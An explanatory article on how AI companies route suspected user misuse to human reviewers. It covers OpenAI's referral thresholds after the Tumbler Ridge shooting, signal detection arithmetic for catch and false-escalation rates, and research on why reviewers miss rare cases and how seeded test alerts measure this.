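# Keeping human reviewers alert to rare AI misuse, and what seeded test alerts do

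## How suspected AI misuse reaches a human reviewer

Companies that offer AI models to the public monitor how people use them. Automated detectors scan conversations for signs of misuse, such as a user planning an attack or writing malware, and send some of what they find to human reviewers as flags, or alerts. Because serious misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, in which the user was, for example, writing a thriller or asking about the news. A few are real cases of serious misuse. The reviewer has to find these and escalate them, which means passing them on for further investigation or action.

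Like reviewers of AI misuse, sonar operators, production-line inspectors and airport screeners have long had to watch for things that seldom appear. They tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Some of these occupations plant artificial targets in ordinary work to keep people alert and measure their performance. No published trial appears to have tested this practice on reviewers of AI misuse, so it is uncertain whether it would help them. Anyone running a review team therefore has to rely on research from the older fields and judge how well each finding applies.

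### From a conversation to an action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a 28 April post about violence and ChatGPT, describes a whole review chain, which starts with software. OpenAI's detection systems include classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), each of Anthropic's classifiers is a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, and several can run at once during a conversation. Some misuse shows only across many interactions, so Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for signs of misuse across an account.

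Automated systems handle many detections without a human reviewer. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude mid-conversation when a classifier suspects spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the model from answering. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user fixates on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

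Other cases go into a queue. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* (undated) gives two reasons for human review: to decide edge cases and to audit the automated systems. Edge cases are selected because they are hard, while an audit would also include cases that were easy for the software. A reviewer who does both has a mixed queue, and the catch rate for one kind of case would be a poor guide to the catch rate for the other.

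At OpenAI, trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation by looking at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They have limited access to information about the user. A reviewer can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, send the case on for more detailed human review, lower its priority or dismiss it. In an August 2025 post that Al-Sibai quoted in a news article, OpenAI described these reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies" with authority to ban accounts.

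When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately and may also ban the user's other accounts. Cases that point to serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the risk and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI reviews users' appeals against enforcement decisions, but if the first reviewer dismisses a real case, nobody appeals, so it may not get a second look unless the same user triggers the detector again.

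A referral to law enforcement can have severe consequences. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a case in which OpenAI gave information about a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of discussing plans over two months to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his queries without ChatGPT's replies.

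### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both confirm that people review some of the flags. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026 to the CyberTipline, the channel through which the company reports child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also lists government requests for user data in the same months, including 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes human oversight as a supplement to automated systems that should reduce mistakes. The letter gives no accuracy figure and leaves the numbers to separate data templates. Anthropic publishes the results of its pre-release evaluations in the system card for each new model family, but the evaluations described in its 2025 post test models and safeguards, not human reviewers.

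The most recent figure is for the last step, referral to law enforcement. OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no count of the conversations behind the referrals, and no breakdown by country or outcome. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, partly on the effectiveness of its safeguards. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, but the company has not said which metrics it will contain.

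An outsider can learn from these documents that trained people review flags and how many reports result. None of the documents gives the reviewers' catch rate (the share of real cases under review that they escalate) or the share of harmless flags they escalate by mistake.

The nearest thing to an outside test of a whole review chain concerns self-harm rather than misuse. ChatGPT can alert parents who link their account to a teenager's. OpenAI told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that it aims to do so within an hour of the prompt. Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, had testers pose as teenagers and discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that only a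 handful of alerts reached the supposed parents' accounts. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* describes a dedicated test with a dozen linked accounts that produced no notifications. OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active and that a technical fault may have delayed messages.

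Even taken at face value, the result does not show which step failed. The detector may have flagged nothing, a reviewer may have dismissed the flags, or the notices may have been held up before they went out. Someone who runs the review desk needs to know how the review step performs, but a test from outside the company measures only the combined performance of all the steps.

### Noticing, judging and acting

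Human review has three steps, and any one of them can fail even when the other two work. A reviewer first has to notice the telling detail, which may be one message in a conversation of several hundred. Someone then has to judge whether it is fiction, an expression of anger or a plan. Finally, someone has to act on that judgement, and in a large company this is often a different person.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which divides human oversight of AI systems into monitoring and intervening. They argue that people can intervene only if they can recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human oversight when it gives people the responsibility but withholds the control. Their framework is about people who oversee AI systems, whereas reviewers of misuse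 mostly watch users, but the distinction seems to apply to both.

The best-documented failure of a review chain at an AI company happened at the last step, the decision whether to tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia and had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police. On 10 February 2026, according to the police, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

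OpenAI said it did not refer the user to the police because the case did not meet its threshold. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company made referrals only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it told reporters it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Some of its staff evidently read the same messages differently. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province alleges that reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders declined. No court has tested that allegation.

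In both versions of events, the reviewers had noticed the problem. The detector flagged the conversations, people read them, and the company thought them bad enough for a ban. People still dispute how much evidence of danger should have been enough to call the police, and who should have made the final decision. More alert reviewers would not have changed the outcome, and the case would have counted as a success in a planted test that measured only whether reviewers noticed the misuse. OpenAI did miss something later, when Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and found that account only after the shooting.

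OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring accounts to the police. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had refined these criteria with outside experts over the preceding months and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the new protocols make more allowance for users who never discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. The standard in the April post is still an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI now accepts less explicit evidence that a case meets it. In April, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

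The number of referrals seems to have risen steeply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, again citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the earlier rate at roughly 15 to 30 a year. The company's newer figure of more than 200 in a single quarter would be over 800 a year. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed people rather than the company. The increase is consistent with a lower threshold for referral, but more users or a more sensitive detector would also raise the count.

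A lower threshold has drawbacks, and people inside OpenAI had argued about them before the shooting. According to Mint, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to settle the criteria by going through about ten cases. The investigators wanted many more referrals, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company has also cited the distress to a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced. In one of the cases, a teenager in Texas had role-played the shooting of his classmates in detail and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper knew of no violence by him since. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more people to be wrongly flagged under the stricter policy, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI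 standard review* (2026). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that low, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy.

Judging a threshold requires counting its effects on all the cases it is applied to, including the harmless ones, so one terrible outcome is not enough to show where the threshold should have been.

### The arithmetic of a review desk

Suppose a company's users hold 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are real misuse. The detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

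- Real cases among the flags: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms among the flags: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- All flags: 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

The prevalence among flags, meaning the share that are real cases, is 90 in 10,089, or about 1 in 112. The detector has raised it from 1 in 10,000, but the reviewer will still see more than a hundred harmless flags for every real one. The reviewer cannot catch the ten cases that the detector missed, because they were never flagged.

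A reviewer either escalates or dismisses each flag, and the flag is either real or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. Escalating a real case is a catch, and dismissing one is a miss. Escalating a harmless flag is a false escalation, and dismissing one is a correct dismissal. Textbooks on signal detection, the theory behind these terms, call a false escalation a "false alarm". A review desk needs separate names for the detector's mistake of flagging something harmless and the reviewer's mistake of escalating it.

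Two quantities determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell real cases from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they escalate. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before escalating. A higher c means fewer escalations and more misses.

The standard model treats each flag as leaving the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, which one can write as a single number. Impressions vary from flag to flag. Those from harmless flags follow a bell curve centred on −d′/2, those from real cases follow one centred on +d′/2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two centres is d′. The reviewer escalates whenever the impression exceeds c. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the model gives:

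- catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-escalation rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Take a reviewer with d′ = 2.5, a value chosen for illustration, and give that reviewer two different criteria.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Φ(1.25) = 89.4% | Φ(0.25) = 59.9% |
| Catches, of 90 real cases | about 80 | about 54 |
| Misses | about 10 | about 36 |
| False-escalation rate | Φ(−1.25) = 10.6% | Φ(−2.25) = 1.22% |
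| False escalations, of 9,999 harmless flags | about 1,056 | about 122 |
| Correct dismissals | about 8,943 | about 9,877 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. With the higher criterion, the team that handles escalations has 934 fewer harmless cases to investigate, but the reviewer misses more than 25 additional real cases. The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The argument inside OpenAI was about a similar criterion at the next stage, which was how much evidence to require before calling the police.

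The table also shows why a catch rate is hard to interpret by itself. A reviewer with d′ = 0.5 and c = 0 would catch the same 59.9% as the cautious reviewer in the right-hand column, but would barely be able to tell real cases from harmless ones and would escalate 40% of the harmless ones, or about 4,000. The cautious reviewer may need only a different instruction, while the other needs training, better information or a different role. To tell them apart, a manager needs both the catch rate and the false-escalation rate, which can be used to calculate d′ and c. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-escalation rate) and c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-escalation rate)]. For the cautious reviewer, the two z values are 0.25 and −2.25, so d′ = 2.5 and c = 1.

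Reviewers' actual impressions may not follow two curves of equal width, and no AI company appears to have published the data needed to check. Misses are also harder to detect in practice than false escalations, which tend to come to light because the next team investigates them or the user appeals. A miss looks exactly like a correct dismissal. The manager of the desk in the example would see about 9,900 dismissed flags and could not know that 36 of them were real without reviewing them all again or waiting for an event like Tumbler Ridge.

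A seeded test alert, or seed, is an artificial case that a manager places in the reviewer's ordinary queue. The manager already knows the correct answer, so if the reviewer dismisses the seed, the manager can recognize it as a miss.

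## Finding out why reviewers miss rare cases

When a reviewer dismisses a seed, the manager knows that the reviewer missed it but not why. The reviewer may have stopped reading before the message that showed misuse, read it and judged it harmless, or pressed the wrong button out of habit. Tiredness or inattention could cause any of these. The reason matters because shorter shifts will not help a reviewer who has never learned what a certain kind of fraud looks like, and training will not help one who knows it well but has stopped concentrating.

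Psychologists have studied most of these causes separately, mainly in experiments where people search pictures for a few seconds at a time. Reviewing a conversation takes longer and requires more interpretation, so some findings apply better than others.

### Rarity and the decision to stop looking

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When the researchers mixed kinds of target that appeared at different rates, volunteers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest, so seeing plenty of one kind did not keep them alert to the others.

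Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, use two thresholds to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People apply a criterion to each item they look at to decide whether it is a target, and a quitting threshold determines how long they search before deciding that there is nothing to find. When targets are rare, the criterion rises and the quitting threshold falls, so people reject more of the targets they look at and leave more targets unexamined.

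In one of Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, a simulated baggage search, 98% of the bags contained a target. Observers reported targets that were not there, the opposite of the mistake people make when targets are rare, and became very slow to declare a bag empty. They did not get faster at reporting a target, although they did so almost every time, which counts against the idea that people simply speed up whichever answer they give most often. In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered the prevalence of targets in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. Observers' criterion for reporting a target and the time they took to answer "absent" followed the wave, while their sensitivity stayed the same. Rarity can therefore make reviewers miss more targets without any loss of skill.

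A high criterion is even the right choice for someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. In the standard model, an impression of strength x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a real case as from a harmless one. If p is the prevalence, the odds that the flag is real are e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p). Escalating is the better bet when these odds exceed 1, which happens when x is greater than

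c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At 50% prevalence, c is 0. The desk in the earlier example had 9,999 harmless flags and 90 real ones. With d′ = 2.5, the formula gives c = ln(111.1)/2.5, or about 1.88. A reviewer with that criterion would catch about 24 of the 90 real cases but make only about 75 mistakes in all. The total would be about 158 at c = 1 and about 1,066 at c = 0. A desk that rates reviewers by the share of decisions they get right therefore rewards them for missing real cases. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a miss were 111 times as bad as a false escalation, the best criterion would be 0 again.

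Some misses may just be slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit in 1,400 displays. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For those with the key, misses rose from 4% to 10%, which was not a statistically significant increase. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses, without being told they had made any, so they had evidently noticed the target just after answering. Participants without the key also sped up before misses, responding on average 231 milliseconds faster than before hits.

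In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, suggest that the cause depends on how hard the search is. In easy searches they found slips of the kind that Fleck and Mitroff describe, but in hard searches people gave up too early. Making people wait before they answered reduced misses only in the easy searches.

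Reviewing a long conversation is probably closer to a hard search. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average. The two researchers doubted that haste explained misses by radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. An undo button would still be an easy way to catch some slips, but a compulsory pause seems unlikely to help a reviewer who has not read far enough.

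When people stop searching depends on how quickly they usually find the target, as well as on prevalence. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which researchers secretly inserted the target into the display after a set time, so that some participants got used to finding it after about two seconds and others after about four. Participants who were used to quick finds inspected fewer items before deciding there was no target. In one experiment they gave up more than three seconds sooner than people who saw unaltered displays, a reduction of 25%. If most real cases in a queue are obvious from the opening messages, reviewers may learn to stop there and miss the cases that become serious later.

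It is less clear whether experts are just as vulnerable. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a mammography study suggesting that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, where miss rates are around 20% to 30%. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease.

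### Kinds of misuse that almost never appear

The overall prevalence of misuse in a review queue combines many kinds of misuse, some far rarer than others. Mitroff and Biggs's *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examines how well people detect very rare items, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of bags. Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Of the game's 78 items, 30 were that rare.

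On the example desk, a category making up 5 of the 90 real cases would be about 0.05% of all flags, well below the frequency at which players found about a quarter of the items. The game does not establish a miss rate for such a category, because its players were not professionals. Players also have little chance to learn what a rare item looks like, whereas a desk can show its reviewers examples of misuse they have never seen in the queue.

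Rare targets are even harder to catch when they are vaguely defined. In *How did I miss that?* (2017), participants searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain broad categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, participants missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the categorical ones. When categorical targets were rare, participants missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the categorical ones. The difference disappeared only when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones. Reviewers face a similar mixture when their policy lists particular threats but also requires them to escalate anything else that looks dangerous.

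### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunted for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that.

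Researchers have since found this drop in detection over time, called the vigilance decrement, in many experiments on monitoring tasks. Detection usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline comes in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can start within a few minutes.

According to expectancy theory, one of several explanations for missed cases, people gradually learn how rare signals are and become less willing to report one. Many experiments fit this explanation, because people require more evidence to report a signal as the session goes on, while their ability to tell signals from noise does not fall. This process could reinforce itself at a review desk, since a reviewer who never learns about missed cases will think real cases are even rarer than they are, and may demand still more evidence.

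Another theory is that monotony lowers arousal, a person's general level of alertness. Lack of sleep does make people worse at monitoring. In one simulated radar task, people detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. But monitoring can also be stressful. Volunteers who kept watch for three hours had raised levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline, and people tend to rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic.

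This strain fits better with resource theory, the idea that performance depends on how much of a limited mental capacity a person can devote to the task. The theory can also help explain why sensitivity itself sometimes falls, mostly when signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or the task makes heavy demands on memory. The National Academies' review contrasts tasks in which everything needed for the decision is in view with tasks in which people must compare what they see with a remembered standard. Added load affects performance more on the second kind. Reviewers who apply a usage policy from memory are doing that kind of task, so displaying the relevant rule next to the conversation might make the work easier to sustain.

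European rules normally limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of X-ray images before a break or a change of task. The laboratory results make some limit sensible, but they do not show that 20 minutes is right for reviewers of AI misuse. People detect less, and their detection declines faster over time, when events arrive quickly. Screeners have to keep up with a line of bags, while a reviewer can often decide when to open the next flag. In some complex tasks, where people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, detection declined little or not at all, although they still missed signals. Reading varied conversations may be more like those tasks than like watching a radar screen. A review desk could set its own limit by comparing how often its reviewers catch seeded test alerts at different times since their last break.

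### Mind wandering

Long runs of harmless flags are boring, and bored people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tried to measure how much of the low-prevalence effect this explains. They analysed data from 60 online participants, who each searched for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They received no feedback on their answers.

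Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and accuracy fell more in the low-prevalence group. That group also reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but the groups did not clearly differ on displays without one.

Dewis and colleagues then compared several statistical models of the misses. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence. It was 8 to 10 times better supported than models that included both, and more than 1,000 times better supported than a model with prevalence alone, according to Bayes factors, which compare how well models account for the data. This does not prove that rarity matters only because it makes people's minds wander.

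The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also estimated how well each model would predict new data, and the models with and without prevalence differed by less than twice the standard error, their threshold for a reliable difference. When they put all the effects into one model, the direct effect of prevalence remained clearly above zero. They conclude that rarity probably increases misses both directly and through mind wandering.

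The method could bias the result in either direction. Dewis and colleagues point out that interrupting people to ask about their thoughts may bring their attention back to the task, and the study would then understate the role of mind wandering. The study could also overstate it, because participants described their thoughts only after they had answered. Someone who has just noticed a mistake may be readier to admit to daydreaming, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants often realised without feedback that they had missed a target.

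Response times also support the threshold account. Participants were quicker to declare a display empty when targets were rare, as they would be with a lower quitting threshold. They were slightly slower when their minds had wandered. Mind wandering also does not explain why Wolfe and Van Wert's observers reported too many targets when nearly every bag contained one. A manager should therefore treat mind wandering as an additional cause of misses and not expect livelier work alone to remove the effect of rarity.

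### From pictures to conversations

There is less evidence on written material. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, much as in the phone game. The low-prevalence effect therefore also occurs with text, but its size there is uncertain. The sample was 33 students, according to a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, and each participant at the 1% rate would have seen only three attacks.

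Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. A misuse detector has the opposite effect on prevalence from an email filter, because it sends suspicious conversations to the reviewer instead of removing them. If the detector raised fewer false alarms, actual misuse would make up a larger share of the queue, which should reduce the misses caused by rarity.

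But the detector also makes the reviewer's judgement harder, because the harmless conversations it flags are the ones that look most like misuse. It may be easy to tell an attack plan from a recipe request, but much harder to tell it from a thriller about the same attack. The reviewer's sensitivity is therefore likely to be lower for flagged conversations than for randomly chosen ones. Wolfe and Van Wert found that sensitivity stayed the same when they changed how often targets appeared, but changing the detector also changes what the harmless items look like.

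Unlike volunteers in search experiments, a reviewer may also get a label for the suspected offence or a highlighted passage. A highlight in the right place shortens the search. If it marks a harmless joke fifty messages before the real threat, the reviewer may check the joke and dismiss the flag without reaching the threat.

Rarity might even make a reviewer too quick to escalate. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual effect with a tendency for people to widen a category when examples of it become rare, and looks at the part feedback plays. A reviewer who rarely sees a genuine threat might start to count angry remarks as threats, which would lead to more false escalations rather than more misses. The desk would need to check both error rates before concluding that a reviewer of rare cases has become too reluctant to escalate.

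### Looking for the cause in the desk's records

To identify the cause, a manager needs flags with known answers, either seeded test alerts or dismissed flags that someone has reviewed again. The desk also has to record when the reviewer opened each flag, how far they scrolled and when they decided. The patterns in the table are inferred from the experiments, so a desk should treat them as leads rather than proof.

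| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many misses and few false escalations, with full reading of each conversation | Criterion too high | See whether the reviewer's notes mention the telling message but explain it away |
| Dismissals that are quick for the length of the conversation, with misses where the evidence comes late | Stopping too soon | See whether scrolling ended before the telling message |
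| Misses of obvious cases after a run of rapid dismissals | Habitual response | Offer an undo button and see whether the reviewer uses it |
| Misses in one category, by several reviewers and at all hours | Very rare or vaguely defined misuse | Ask reviewers to describe an example of the category |
| More misses as time since the last break increases | Vigilance decrement | See whether the catch rate recovers after a break |
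| Scattered misses, with long pauses and no scrolling | Mind wandering | Give the reviewer a similar case on another day |

Decision times are only useful if the manager allows for the length and difficulty of the conversations. Dismissing a two-line request in ten seconds is reasonable, but dismissing a conversation with several hundred messages that quickly is alarming. Slow decisions are also hard to interpret, since the reviewer may have been daydreaming or thinking hard. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, mind wandering changed response times so little that no manager could identify it from the timing of a single decision.

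Misses that cluster at certain hours can have several causes. Reviewers may have gone too long without a break, or the time of day may matter. The National Academies' review reports that lack of sleep impairs monitoring most in the early morning. A night shift may also receive different flags from a day shift, perhaps because its users live in other countries. If the manager spreads comparable test alerts randomly across shifts, a difference in catch rates is more likely to come from the reviewers than from the cases.

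Showing a missed case a second time can show whether the first miss was bad luck. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) distinguish stochastic errors, in which someone misses a target by chance, from deterministic errors, in which some property of the target or scene makes it hard to find. A deterministic error is likely to happen again when the same display reappears.

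Suppose reviewers dismiss 30 of 100 seeded alerts, and the manager gives those 30 to colleagues with the same overall catch rate. If the misses were pure chance, the colleagues should dismiss about 30% of them, or 9. If they dismiss 25, either most of the team fails to recognise something about these cases or the whole team demands too much evidence. Asking the reviewers to explain a few of their decisions should help to show which. Using colleagues also avoids the risk that the first reviewer might remember the conversation, a risk that hardly arises with pictures of shapes.

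The remedy depends on why reviewers miss cases. *Errors in visual search* (2024) suggests that when targets are clearly visible, misses may be almost entirely due to chance, and that little except more time and attention will reduce them. When targets were harder to see, more of the misses were deterministic, and a simple intervention that drew attention to those targets prevented some of the misses. If reviewers' misses were all due to chance, a second independent reading would reduce a 30% miss rate to 9%. It would help much less with a kind of misuse that none of the reviewers recognises.

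## Working out what a flag is worth and limiting the harm of false alarms

If a reviewer on the example desk treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion is 1.88, at which the reviewer would miss about three-quarters of the real cases. Few review teams would accept that, because missing someone who is planning an attack usually does far more harm than sending a novelist's conversation to a colleague for a second look. The criterion therefore has to reflect how much harm each mistake does.

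### The best criterion

Let q be the probability that a flag is real, given everything the reviewer has read. Dismissing the flag has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss), and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false escalation). Escalating is the better choice when the odds q/(1 − q) exceed the cost of a false escalation divided by the cost of a miss. The standard model gives those odds as e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) for an impression of strength x at prevalence p, so the rule becomes e^(d′x) > β, where

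β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false escalation / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms turns this into x > c, where

c = ln β / d′

Escalating is worthwhile when a real case is more than β times as likely as a harmless flag to produce the reviewer's impression. On the example desk, (1 − p)/p is about 111. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false escalation, β is about 0.11 and c is about −0.88.

A negative criterion follows from treating a missed case as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, any flag with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real is worth escalating, and an unread flag already has a 1 in 112 chance. The reviewer therefore reads to find a good reason to dismiss the flag, and should dismiss it only if what they read is at least nine times as likely to come from a harmless flag as from a real case.

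The answer depends heavily on the cost ratio. The table holds d′ at 2.5 and gives expected counts for the desk's 90 real cases and 9,999 harmless flags.

| Cost of a miss, in false escalations | β | Best c | Real cases missed | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 1.88 | 66 | 9 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 0.96 | 35 | 134 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 10 | 981 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | −0.88 | 1.5 | 3,552 |
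| 10,000 | 0.011 | −1.80 | 0.1 | 7,087 |

A desk with the wrong criterion can do worse than a desk with no reviewers. If the true ratio is 1,000 to 1 and all losses are counted in false escalations, the best criterion gives a loss of about 5,050, and escalating every flag unread gives 9,999. A skilled reviewer's loss is about 10,560 with c = 0 and about 36,200 with c = 1.

The formula assumes that the last false escalation does no more harm than the first. In practice, the next team would receive about 3,550 harmless cases along with 88 or 89 real ones, and if it could investigate only 500, the rest would wait. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount a 2013 case at the US retailer Target, where a new detection tool spotted malware that thieves had installed to steal customers' card details. The company's security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to colleagues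 in Minneapolis, who ignored it. An overloaded team may still miss a real case that a reviewer escalates to it.

The harm done by a false escalation also depends on what happens next. A second reading by a colleague takes a few minutes, while a visit from the police can frighten a family, so a company should require little evidence to escalate at the first step and much more at the last. The acceptable ratio of false alarms to avoided misses should differ between categories too, since missing a spammer is much less serious than missing a poisoner. The people responsible for the policy can set it by deciding, for each category, how many harmless cases the next team should investigate to avoid one miss. If they don't, each reviewer will use their own ratio.

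### How false alarms change later responses

A reviewer may not keep to even a well-chosen criterion after hundreds of false alarms. Researchers call a weaker response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a term associated with psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing on disaster warnings, reports that people become less likely to act ahead of a hazard when its warnings have a high ratio of false alarms.

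People might respond less to an alarm for several reasons. They may have correctly learned that it is usually wrong and given it less weight, which is rational discounting. They may have lost trust in it and given it less weight than it deserves. Or they may be overloaded by the number of alarms, or by repeats of the same one, regardless of how many are false.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

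Matching gives poor results if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, ignoring every alarm is correct 75% of the time, while answering a random quarter of them is correct only 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. On the example desk, a reviewer who escalated a random 0.9% of flags would catch, on average, less than one of the 90 real cases. A reviewer can do much better by reading the conversations.

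Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much difference it makes when people can check whether an alarm is true. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm warned of faulty products while participants did other work. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true.

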